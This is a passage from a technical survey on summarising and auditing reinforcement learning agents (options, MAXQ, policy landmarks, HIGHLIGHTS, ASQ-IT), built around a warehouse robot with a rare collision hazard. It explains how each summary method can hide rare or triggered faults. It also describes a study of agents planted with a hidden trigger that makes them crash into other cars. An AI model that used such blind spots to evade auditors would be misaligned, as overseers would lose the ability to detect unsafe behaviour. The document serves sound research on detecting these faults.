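If the models are correct, a planner that uses options earns the reward it expects, which Sutton and colleagues contrast with planning over groups of states. The averages are accurate, but the models leave out the states between start and end. In one of their examples, an agent moves around four rooms joined by hallways, and each option leads from a room to one of its hallways. The planner found an optimal policy in two rounds of calculation when the goal was in a hallway. With the hallway options alone, it could never reach a goal in the middle of a room, because those options end only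 in hallways. A hazard in the middle of a room would be missing from the list of end states for the same reason.

### A delivery that meets the hazard

Suppose "carry the load to the dock" takes 200 steps, and each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a person being ahead. The chance of this happening at least once during a delivery is 1 − 0.9999^200, or 2.0%. Variant A drives on and has a 50% chance of a collision each time, so it collides on about 1% of deliveries. This loses it about 1 unit per delivery on average. If a safe delivery earns 50 units, the reward in variant A's model is 49, ignoring discounting. A harmless robot that wastes ten steps on every delivery, losing 0.1 units on each step, would also have a reward of 49.

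The end state provides little more information. If the robot continues to the dock after a collision, the end state doesn't change. If the collision ends the option, the dock's entry falls by 1%, from 0.134 to 0.133, and a new entry of about 0.004 appears for "stopped after a collision". Arriving one step late would also lower the dock's entry by 1%, so the auditor would have to notice the small new entry to tell the two apart. Near misses don't change either part of the model.

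Variant B is harder to detect at the level of options, because its acceleration at the hazard is part of "carry the load to the dock" and no longer has the separate node it had in Topin and Veloso's graph.

### Keeping the worst moment

A designer can fix much of this by adding one number to the model: u(s), the chance that the option enters an unsafe state before it ends. From a safe starting state,

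u(s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) × [1 if s′ is unsafe, otherwise (1 − β(s′)) u(s′)],

summed over actions a and next states s′. For variant A, u is 2.0%, whether or not a collision follows. The definition of "unsafe" needs some care. Even a safe robot has a person ahead on 2% of its deliveries, so the unsafe set should cover only moments when the robot has just driven on with a person ahead. (The state then has to include the robot's last action.)

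An auditor needs about 150 deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe moment. That is 30,000 steps, the same as before, because options don't reduce the data needed. Finding the fault from average reward would take longer. If ordinary delays make a safe robot's reward vary with a standard deviation of 10 units, a loss of 1 unit amounts to two standard errors only after about 400 deliveries. The auditor would also have to know a safe robot's average reward.

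Another possibility is to give every state a danger score and keep the highest score from each delivery. This avoids a sharp line between safe and unsafe, but averaging those highest scores would again hide a rare hazard. If the hazard scores 50 and everything else scores 1, the average is only 2. The summary should show the highest scores themselves or their distribution.

The length of the stretch also changes how common the hazard appears to be:

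| Length of stretch | Stretches with the hazard, if steps are independent | Stretches with the hazard, if each encounter lasts ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One delivery (200 steps) | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| One shift (20,000 steps) | 86% | 18% |
| Five shifts (100,000 steps) | over 99.9% | 63% |

Variant A's average loss is 0.005 units a step in every row, but as the stretch gets longer, the hazard becomes more noticeable in a record of whether it *ever* occurred. If stretches are too long, though, nearly all of them contain the hazard, and an auditor can't tell a robot that endangers someone once a week from one that does so every hour.

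Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, do the opposite and split an action's value into the outcome expected at each future step, which can be a reward or the probability of an event. If people cross the robot's route only between steps 91 and 110, the hazard's probability is 0.1% on each of those steps and zero on the others, so the auditor can see when the hazard can occur. But adding up these probabilities doesn't give the chance that it ever occurs. If each encounter lasts ten steps, it is counted ten times, so the sum is 2% although only 0.2% of deliveries include an encounter.

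### Which details a subtask can ignore

Describing behaviour as a set of subtasks also makes it possible to use a different grouping of states in each one. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gives five conditions under which this is safe for learning. In MAXQ, the value of choosing a subtask is the reward expected during the subtask plus the reward expected afterwards, while the agent completes the larger task. Dietterich's example is a taxi that fetches and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 squares:

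| Condition | When the agent can ignore a detail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Max node irrelevance | It affects neither the subtask's rewards nor how the relevant details change | The passenger's destination, while the taxi drives to a given place |
| Leaf irrelevance | It doesn't affect the expected reward of a single action | The taxi's position, because every move costs 1 point |
| Result distribution irrelevance | It doesn't affect where the subtask ends (or when, if there is a discount) | The taxi's starting position, once it has fetched the passenger |
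| Termination | The subtask always completes the larger task, so no later reward remains to be estimated | Delivering the passenger |
| Shielding | The subtask can't run in that state | Delivering a passenger who isn't in the taxi |

Together, these conditions reduce the number of values the agent has to store from 14,000 to 632. Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000.

All five conditions concern rewards, transitions and the points where subtasks end. If the warehouse robot's reward includes collisions, the first two conditions require "carry the load to the dock" to take people into account. If the reward omits collisions and people don't affect how the robot moves, the designer can drop "person ahead", as with the criteria for merging states. The third condition lets the larger task ignore everything that happened before the robot reached the dock, apart from its effect on average reward. The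 conditions also assume that the policy ignores the dropped details, which is false for variant B.

Dietterich also describes a taxi that loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. The reward for a move then depends on the fuel level, so the conditions don't allow the agent to ignore fuel in the driving subtask, even though intuitively it should be able to, since choosing when to refuel belongs to the larger task. Dietterich has the designer assign the penalty to the larger task instead. This is sensible for learning, but if a designer did the same with a penalty for collisions, the description of "carry the load to the dock" would no longer need to mention people.

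An auditor should also check whether the agent can interrupt a subtask. In Dietterich's experiments, the passenger sometimes chose a new destination just after the taxi set off. An agent that had to finish each subtask was slow to respond, while one that could reconsider at every step eventually reached optimal performance. Two warehouse robots could have the same options even if only one of them can interrupt a delivery when a person is ahead.

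### Landmarks that every successful run passes

In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) summarise a policy by its *policy landmarks*, which are facts that become true at some point on every run from the start to the goal under that policy. For a trip to catch a flight, these might be reaching the station, the airport shuttle, the airport and then gate 10. Policy landmarks can differ from the landmarks of the task itself, which hold for every possible way of reaching the goal. A taxi ride is a landmark of a policy that always uses a taxi, even if other travellers take the train.

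The method needs a model of the environment and a table of every state the policy can reach, with the action it takes there. It then works as follows:

1. Turn each reachable state into one action of a simplified planning problem. The action becomes available once all the facts of that state have been true.
2. Let the action make true every fact that could result from the policy's real action, and let no fact ever become false again.
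3. Use a standard planning algorithm to find the facts that every solution needs, and the order in which they become true.

The simplified problem allows everything the real policy can do and some things it can't. Any fact that every solution to it requires must therefore occur on every successful run of the real policy, so the method never reports a false landmark. It can miss some real ones, but Sreedharan and colleagues describe a larger version, with a separate action for each possible outcome, that includes them all.

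Nobody sets the number of landmarks in advance. Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on planning problems from past competitions and found these averages:

| Problem | Landmarks of the task | Landmarks of the policy | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |
| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Triangle tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |

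The number of landmarks depends on how much the runs vary. If the agent always takes the same route, every state on it supplies landmarks, and the summary is as long as the run. In such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest starting with the task's landmarks.

They also asked people on Mechanical Turk to read a policy and choose four of 13 facts for a summary. The 41 participants who passed the comprehension questions chose landmarks 76.2% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 46% in one scenario and 38% in the other. The study shows that landmarks resemble what people would put in a summary, but it didn't test whether readers could predict the agent's behaviour from them.

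### A rare event can remove a landmark

The warehouse hazard can't be a landmark, because 98% of deliveries reach the dock without it. Even an event on 99% of deliveries wouldn't qualify. Failed runs don't count, so a collision that ends the delivery has no effect on the landmarks. The method needs only one possible run that reaches the goal, so a robot that usually crashes could have the same landmarks as one that always arrives.

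Rare behaviour can remove a landmark. Suppose the robot should weigh every load before it leaves. "Load weighed" is a landmark only if it holds for every successful run that the model allows, so it disappears from the list if the robot can skip the scales even once in a million deliveries and still reach the dock. The strict labelling rule that McCalmon and colleagues rejected for CAPS similarly drops a statement after a single exception. An auditor who knows which safety steps to expect can look for missing ones. However, a listed landmark is guaranteed to hold for every successful run only if the list is computed from a complete table of states. Landmarks estimated from 1,000 logged deliveries would probably still include "load weighed", because the logs would be unlikely to contain such a rare exception.

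Sreedharan and colleagues also let the user ask for the landmarks between two chosen points. An auditor could choose a state with a person ahead as the start and the dock as the end. "Robot stopped" would be a landmark for a robot that always brakes, but not for variant A or B. This result doesn't depend on how often the hazard occurs, but the auditor has to think of starting from that state.

A landmark can also contain alternatives joined by "or". At the extreme, Sreedharan and colleagues show that a list of such landmarks can cover every state the policy can reach. The summary would then include the hazard, but only as one item in a very long list of alternatives, with nothing marking it as dangerous. The researchers don't recommend such summaries.

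### What is easier to see over a long stretch

Some faults can't be seen in single steps. A robot circling a pillar drives forward and turns, just as it does on any delivery. A policy graph can hide the loop by averaging over all the steps spent in a zone. Suppose 99 visits to a zone take 100 steps each, and on one more visit the robot circles for 10,100 steps before it leaves. The graph would give a 0.5% chance of leaving the zone on each step, which implies an average stay of 200 steps and practically no chance of one longer than 10,000. A list of how long each visit took would reveal the loop.

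The option's model would also change, because late arrival lowers the entry for the dock. But a low entry could result from either delay or failure, so it is better to record the two separately. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), on verifiable robots, describes a skill by the joint probability of its end state and duration, and notes that a skill can stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. Landmarks don't reveal loops, since a robot that circles for hours before reaching the dock passes the same landmarks as one that goes straight there.

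Slow drift is similar. If the robot moves 1 mm off course on each step and its sensors are accurate to 10 mm, no single step looks wrong, but after 200 steps it is 200 mm off course. In Dietterich's fuel example, too, each move uses one unit of fuel and only the total is dangerous.

In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that grouping stretches of behaviour can expose such faults. They trained a neural network to convert sequences of states and actions into a small set of codes, connected the codes in a graph, and divided the graph into clusters. In a grid world with lava, the clusters included "crossing lava", "running into obstacle/wall" and "stuck at obstacle/wall". In the submarine game Seaquest, one cluster was "agent killed".

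The agents in these tests were only partly trained, reaching at most a third of the best performance, so they often failed. Rishav and colleagues also say it is hard to confirm visually what the "stuck" cluster represents. Their published formula adds the squared distance between two codes to their similarity, which would tend to join unlike behaviours, the opposite of what they intend. They chose the number of codes partly by how many were in use, which favours a small set and could leave a rare behaviour without a code.

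### Choosing the time scale

Designers often set the time scale directly. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, most methods in one large family of skill-discovery methods run each skill for exactly n steps. If n is 50, a 400-step loop is split into eight stretches of driving and turning, none of which looks unusual. If n is 20,000, a one-second lapse is a tiny part of the stretch.

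*OPID* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, summarizes behaviour at two time scales. A language model reads each completed attempt and writes one lesson about the whole attempt, such as a workflow that succeeded or a failure to avoid. It also writes lessons about single steps on which the outcome strongly depended. The whole-attempt lessons are broad and stable, while the single-step lessons are more precise but apply to few situations. An auditor could similarly record durations and end states for whole deliveries, and keep a separate record of the most dangerous steps. However, *OPID* selects steps for their effect on success, so it might leave out a near miss on a successful delivery.

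Other researchers learn a skill-level description by testing an agent whose workings they can't see. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) search for informative test tasks and use the results to rule out incorrect models of what the agent can do. The earlier method in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) is guaranteed to find every capability its vocabulary can express, but only as the number of recorded runs approaches infinity. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves more generally that black-box tests can't, in general, guarantee properties that must hold in every case, even for some simple and well-structured kinds of model. "Never drives on with a person ahead" is such a property, and describing the robot in terms of skills doesn't make it easier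 to certify from tests alone.

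## HIGHLIGHTS: showing a few important moments

Policy graphs and options leave out details of each state or step. A video clip keeps those details by showing every step and the agent's surroundings, but a few clips cover almost none of the policy. Five 40-step clips show only 200 steps, while the warehouse robot has 80 million possible states. What an auditor can learn from clips therefore depends almost entirely on how the designer picks them.

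### Picking clips by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm of the same name that looks for moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q^π(s, a) − min Q^π(s, a), over all actions a.

For a car, a city turn has low importance if the next one leads to the destination just as quickly, but a motorway exit has high importance if missing it means a long detour.

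In the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, the algorithm ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept a list of five moments, replacing the least important one whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen moment. The designer sets the number and length of the clips but no minimum importance. The list therefore fills up even if little is at stake, and if there are six dangerous moments, at least one is left out.

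To stop clips from overlapping, the algorithm ignores the 49 steps after each moment it adds, so it can miss a more important moment. For example, if importance rises as the warehouse robot approaches a person, the algorithm adds the first step that scores high enough and skips the more dangerous steps just after it. The clip keeps that first step's lower score, so a later moment can replace it more easily.

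A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, tries to keep the clips different from one another. It compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list (for example, by the distance between their features) and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A less important moment can therefore stay on the list if it looks unlike the others.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested both versions on a Pac-Man game. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 on average. Participants saw clips of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play for them. They earned a bonus if they chose the better agent.

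The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips from the agent's play, which is what people would see if they watched until they ran out of time. The second had 48 participants and added the diverse version. Amir and Amir report *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio compares these odds for two kinds of summary. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if people chose correctly half the time with the weaker kind:

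| Comparison | Odds ratio | Correct choices, if the weaker kind gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips (experiment 1) | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips (experiment 1) | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips (experiment 2) | 3.06 | 75% |
| Diverse version against random clips (experiment 2) | 5.15 | 84% |
| Diverse version against HIGHLIGHTS, two weaker agents only (experiment 2) | 4.2 | 81% |

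In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only in the comparison between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. The paper gives p = 0.001 for the overall advantage, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. In the second experiment, the diverse version beat plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

The first clips did worst when participants chose between the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that participants mistook the strongest agent's early risk-taking for bad play. An auditor who simply watches an agent until time runs out could make the same mistake.

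These experiments show that well-chosen clips help people judge overall skill. They don't test whether people can find a rare fault in an agent that otherwise plays well. Results also vary with the task. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what agents valued most, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man, but made no significant difference in a motorway simulation. The method is still a common baseline, including for the written summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

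### Confidence without accuracy

Participants' confidence didn't reliably show whether they had chosen correctly. In the second Pac-Man experiment, they chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. On the easiest pair of agents, the diverse version made them more confident than plain HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir guess that participants thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it left out.

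An experiment on a different subject supports this guess. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. Some read an article with three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side. The one-sided articles shifted recommendations by more than 30 percentage points in either direction. Their readers felt as well informed as those who had read everything, and were more confident (71 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale). Those who then read the missing arguments became slightly less confident.

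The experiment used written arguments, not clips of agents, but an auditor is in a similar position. Someone who sees five clips of a robot handling difficult moments well has no obvious reason to think about the moments that were left out. So asking viewers how sure they are is a bad way to check whether a summary is detailed enough.

### The warehouse hazard in five clips

Suppose the warehouse robot's Q-values are accurate, and the gap between its best and worst actions is 50 units when a person is ahead and 1 unit elsewhere. If the simulated runs include a moment with a person ahead, the list will include it too, however many ordinary steps the runs contain, because the rule ignores how often states are visited.

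The rule also doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, so HIGHLIGHTS can expose both variants. The auditor would see variant A drive on towards the person and variant B accelerate, while the same kind of clip of a safe robot would show it braking.

HIGHLIGHTS can show the hazard only if it occurs in the simulation. Fifty runs of 400 steps miss it 14% of the time if steps are independent, and 82% of the time if each encounter lasts ten steps. With 750 runs, the 82% falls to 5%. The extra runs take only computing time, because the auditor still watches 200 steps.

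More runs don't help if the agent never reaches the dangerous states from its usual starting points. Frost, Watkins and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), using an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten clips, then chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do from the unfamiliar room. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Participants who had seen the moments when the policy was most certain of its action were right 14.6% of the time, and those who had seen random clips were right 4% of the time. Both sets of clips showed the agent only where it did well, so they seem to have misled people.

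Frost and colleagues then used a separate exploring policy to steer the agent into varied states before letting it act for itself. Viewers of those clips were right 36.4% of the time, better than the other groups but barely above chance. Each group had only ten people, and on a second task, predicting success or failure, viewers of all three kinds of clip did about equally well.

Restarting an agent from situations in which it failed during training can find a known type of failure with less testing. Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall by their humanoid agent this way, about a tenth as many as with random testing. But one of the five agents did not fall from any of the old situations, though it could still fall from others.

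Even if the hazard occurs, the method has two more weaknesses. First, similar moments can fill the list. If the robot passes a ramp on every delivery and would lose 80 units by driving off the edge, all five clips may show the ramp. The diverse version would normally keep one ramp clip and leave room for the hazard. But if a person stands beside the ramp, the algorithm may compare that moment only with the ramp clip, find it less important and discard it, even if the other four clips show nothing of interest.

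Clips also don't show how often their events happen. If one clip out of five shows a person, a reader could think the robot meets people a fifth of the time. Each clip shows only one outcome, so there is a 50% chance that variant A's clip shows it driving on and hitting nobody. In the Pac-Man experiments, participants often explained their choice by a single event, such as a ghost catching the weaker agent. Amir and Amir recommend showing how likely each state is. A caption such as "2 of 20,000 simulated steps" would do this, and could also give the share of those steps that ended in a collision.

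### When the agent misjudges the danger

Assuming that Q-values are accurate is a serious problem when the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, as many agents do. If such a robot's Q-value for braking were 50 units higher than for driving on, it would brake. If it drives on, its Q-values are wrong, and they may differ very little between the two actions. HIGHLIGHTS would then treat the hazard as an ordinary moment. The method is therefore weakest at finding faults caused by errors in the agent's own Q-values, which are among the faults an auditor most needs to find.

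HIGHLIGHTS can still expose such a fault if the agent's Q-values mark *some* action as dangerous but the agent chooses the wrong one. It can also do so if the policy and the Q-values come from separate networks, since the policy may then make a mistake that shows up in the Q-values. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to identify important states, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. A separate estimate of the chance of a collision would also help, as it would with an Abstract Policy Graph.

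Even with accurate Q-values, the gap between best and worst can be uninformative, because nearly every state may offer some terrible action that the agent would never take. Suppose the robot is in a narrow aisle, where turning means hitting a shelf:

| Action | Q-value with nobody ahead | Q-value with a person ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 38 | 40 |
| Slow down | 39 | 39 |
| Drive on | 40 | −10 |
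| Accelerate | 39 | −20 |
| Turn into the shelf | −60 | −60 |
| **Best minus worst** | 100 | 100 |
| **Best minus second-best** | 1 | 1 |
| **Best minus average** | 20.8 | 42.2 |

The original measure can't distinguish the two states, because the shelf is equally dangerous in both. Septon and colleagues used the gap between the best and second-best actions for Pac-Man, where some moves are redundant. That also fails here, because slowing down is almost as good as braking. Only the gap between the best action and the average distinguishes the hazardous state from the other. But averaging dilutes the effect of a single bad action. If the robot had 200 actions and only one would lose 50 units, that action would add just 0.25 units to the gap.

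### Critical states

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state *critical* if the value of the best action exceeds the average action value by more than a threshold, or if the policy's action entropy there is low. The entropy version needs an agent that acts randomly when little is at stake, because a nearly deterministic policy would make every state look critical. They therefore trained their agents to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible.

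The most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps were sorted into ten clusters, and the most critical state from each was displayed. Clustering reduces repetition, as the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS does. But the recording may not contain the warehouse hazard, and even if it does, the hazard state can be left out if its cluster contains a more critical state.

Huang and colleagues also want people to notice what is missing from a summary. If none of a self-driving car's critical states contains a red light, the car may not have learned that stopping at one matters. Noticing such gaps could partly make up for an agent's poor Q-values, since a danger the agent doesn't recognise would be missing from the summary.

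People found such gaps hard to spot. Researchers showed 72 participants sets of critical states for the game Pong, some with a deliberate error. Participants trusted the agent much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state, but a missing critical state did not significantly lower their trust. A missing state is also ambiguous, as the fallen pole was in the CAPS graph.

A second study, with 60 participants, compared two driving policies, one that crashed about once every 700 steps and another that crashed about once every 640. The second also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy. Those who watched a minute of continuous driving or saw random states made no such distinction. The result is encouraging for choosing between similar agents, although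 both policies crashed too often for the crashes to count as rare events.

### Choosing examples for a particular viewer

Importance scores take no account of how people generalise from what they see. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, instead chose the examples from which a simulated viewer could best reconstruct the whole policy. They tried two kinds of viewer:

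- An *imitation* viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states.
- An *inverse reinforcement learning* viewer works out what reward the agent seems to be pursuing, then predicts the actions that would earn it.

In simulations, a summary usually worked best for the kind of viewer it was designed for. On the questions later given to people, simulated viewers predicted 67% to 100% of actions correctly from matched summaries and 11% to 33% from mismatched ones.

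The results for 147 human participants were weaker. In a simulation of HIV treatment, 78% described comparing similar cases, as an imitation viewer would. They predicted 45% of actions correctly with summaries made for imitation and 33% with the other kind; guessing would get 25%. In a grid world, accuracy was 38% and 37% with the two kinds. Participants used different strategies there, and those who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, while those who described imitation got 27%. A single summary of an agent may therefore not suit everyone. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that the choice of examples should also depend on what the viewer already believes.

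The type of viewer matters for the warehouse hazard too. From one example of variant A driving on, an imitation viewer can correctly predict that it will drive on everywhere, including towards people, but nothing in the example draws attention to the danger. The hazard is much more informative for a viewer who infers rewards. A robot that drives towards a person when it could brake can't be pursuing a reward with a heavy penalty for collisions, which is a reason to include that moment in a summary for this viewer. The inference assumes that the robot acts sensibly for *some* reward. If it drives on by mistake, the viewer will be wrong about its goal, though not about the risk.

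### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries can make two agents look alike, because good agents often agree on which moments matter most and act the same way in them. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore proposed showing moments when the two agents would act differently. One agent leads, and at each step the algorithm checks what the other would do. When they disagree, the algorithm lets the second agent act on its own for a few steps, records both paths, and then has it follow the leader again. The agents later swap roles. The algorithm ranks disagreements by how much the final states of the two paths differ in value, where a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates after they are put on a common scale.

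In one test, 74 participants compared agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The three agents had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements between the agents identified the better one significantly more often for all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. In a second test, 45 people had to identify the habits of motorway drivers. Disagreements gave a significant advantage in one of the two comparisons, mostly because a HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show one car only in the bottom lane. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in either test, despite the large gap in accuracy in the first.

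An auditor can use the second agent to find hazards that the first one doesn't recognise. If variant A runs alongside a robot that brakes for people, the two disagree at every hazard step, even if A's own Q-values show no danger. But the ranking uses only the value of the end states. If a collision carries a penalty of 100 units and the robot then continues on its way, the value of the end state doesn't include that penalty, so the disagreement may look trivial. Adding the reward received along each path would fix this. The method doesn't help if both robots have the same fault, because they will then agree at the hazard.

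Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, used a related approach to compare an agent before and after an update. Their 280 participants corrected an agent in a grid world with lava, then judged whether its new policy was better overall. When the update had made the agent worse, 72.7% of judgements were correct among people who saw both versions on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, compared with 42.0% among people who saw them on the board where they had given their corrections. The two groups were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction was no better a guide than confidence. The board was chosen using a score that penalised lava, so this method too can highlight only dangers included in the score.

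## ASQ-IT: letting the auditor ask for particular behaviour

With HIGHLIGHTS, the designer's rule determines what every viewer sees. An auditor who suspects that a robot misbehaves near people may find that none of the five clips shows a person. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) presents a tool that lets the auditor describe a kind of moment and finds recorded clips that match. The tool needs recordings of the agent in a simulator but not the agent's Q-values, so it can still find the relevant clip when the agent misjudges a danger.

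### From a question to a clip

The designer runs the agent many times and stores the recordings in a library. An expert in the task writes yes/no predicates, and a program checks which are true in each frame. In the highway version, the agent drives a green car among blue ones on a four-lane road. The predicates describe which lane the green car is in (lane 1 is at the top of the screen) and where it is relative to other cars, such as behind or above one.

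The user fills in drop-down menus for the first frame, the last frame and what happens in between. The tool translates these choices into a formula of *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, a language for describing how facts change over a sequence that ends. Besides "and" and "not", it uses these operators:

| Operator | What it requires of a clip |
|---|---|
| next p | p holds in the second frame |
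| eventually p (written F p) | p holds in at least one frame |
| always p (written G p) | p holds in every frame |
| p until q | q holds in some frame, and p holds in every frame before it |

Suppose a user wants clips in which the green car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The formula is

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4.

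In a clip that ends, "eventually always lane 4" just means that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame. Here is an invented recording to search:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The tool converts the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and signals when it finds a match. It reads forwards and stops at frame 7, the earliest frame where a matching clip can end. A mirrored automaton then reads backwards from frame 7 and stops at frame 3, the nearest frame where the clip can start. The user sees frames 3 to 7, and the search resumes at frame 8.

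The search reads each recording at most twice, so searching a library ten times as long takes about ten times as long. In a test of ten queries, on average, building the automaton took 1.2 seconds, searching took 0.2 seconds and making the video took 0.4 seconds.

The tool also discards clips that are too short or too long. Without an upper limit, a clip could satisfy the conditions on its first and last frames but contain minutes of unrelated driving. But the limit would also exclude a clip of a warehouse robot that circles a pillar for hours on its way to the dock.

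### Can people write the questions?

Amitai and colleagues tested the menus on 40 people without training in logic, who had to match queries to clips or written descriptions. Each question had four possible answers. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. An auditor who made either mistake could be reassured by clips of the wrong situation.

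Judging an agent from a formula alone is much harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of temporal-logic rules would guarantee that a team won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time, and they tended to approve rules that allowed the team to lose. Rewriting the rules as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. ASQ-IT uses the formula only to select clips, and the user judges the agent by watching them.

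### Looking for a hidden trigger

To test whether the tool helps people find faults, Amitai and colleagues built two agents that drove normally until a trigger condition was met, then switched to a different policy. One agent then favoured the top lane. The other tried to collide with other cars once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen.

Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning took part in individual sessions of about 45 minutes, thinking aloud while the paper's first author watched. Eight used ASQ-IT, which showed up to four random matches per query and could load more. The other five had 40 clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS, with the most important first. There were three tasks:

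1. *Elimination.* Explore the agent that favours the top lane, choose its trigger from four options and describe the change in behaviour.
2. *Hypothesis generation.* Watch two clips of the colliding agent that include the trigger, and suggest what the trigger might be. The researchers told participants what the fault was.
3. *Verification.* Use the assigned tool to test these suggestions, revise them if necessary, and give one final answer.

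All eight ASQ-IT users solved the elimination task, and six recognised the trigger as soon as they queried it. The paper gives no success rate for the HIGHLIGHTS group, who mostly chose the option they had seen most often. For the other tasks, participants scored 3 points for naming only the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one:

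| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two clips | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score after two clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched during verification | 30 | 47 |

ASQ-IT users made about six queries each during verification. One student suspected from the start that the trigger was "lane 2 and above a car", and queried that combination, then "above a car" in any lane, then lane 2 by itself. The student correctly concluded that the trigger needed both conditions. Six of the eight users revised their suggestions, and four of those six improved their score.

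In the HIGHLIGHTS group, three people rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer. They couldn't request a clip that would prove them wrong, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help. Participants also complained that clips tended to show moments close to a crash but didn't always include the trigger.

The evidence that ASQ-IT led to better answers is weak. Amitai and colleagues report no significance test, and Fisher's exact test on the final answers (4 of 8 correct with ASQ-IT, 1 of 5 with HIGHLIGHTS) gives p = 0.56. The changes in score look more convincing. ASQ-IT users gained 0.9 points on average and HIGHLIGHTS users lost 0.6 (p is about 0.05 in a permutation test). But the HIGHLIGHTS group started with higher scores, and the scoring also put them at a disadvantage because four of the five had made two suggestions, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT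 users. Anyone who had earned 2 points for including the right suggestion then had to choose between the two for the final answer.

The study also provides little evidence on whether a fixed summary hides conditional misbehaviour, because participants already knew that something was wrong and had either a list of possible triggers or two clips of the fault. The HIGHLIGHTS group could see the faulty driving but had trouble identifying its cause.

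The trigger doesn't seem to have been rare either. The paper doesn't give its frequency, but being in lane 2 near another car is ordinary on a busy four-lane road. The faulty policy then took over, so a single trigger could produce a long stretch of bad driving. The warehouse robot's fault, by contrast, occurs on one step in 10,000 and ends when the person moves away.

### What the auditor still has to guess

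ASQ-IT would work very well for the warehouse hazard if the auditor thought to ask about people. If each encounter lasts ten steps, a library of a million steps contains about ten encounters. The auditor could ask for clips that start with a person ahead, watch them all in a few minutes, and see variant A drive on or variant B accelerate. HIGHLIGHTS might leave out those encounters if its list were full of ramps.

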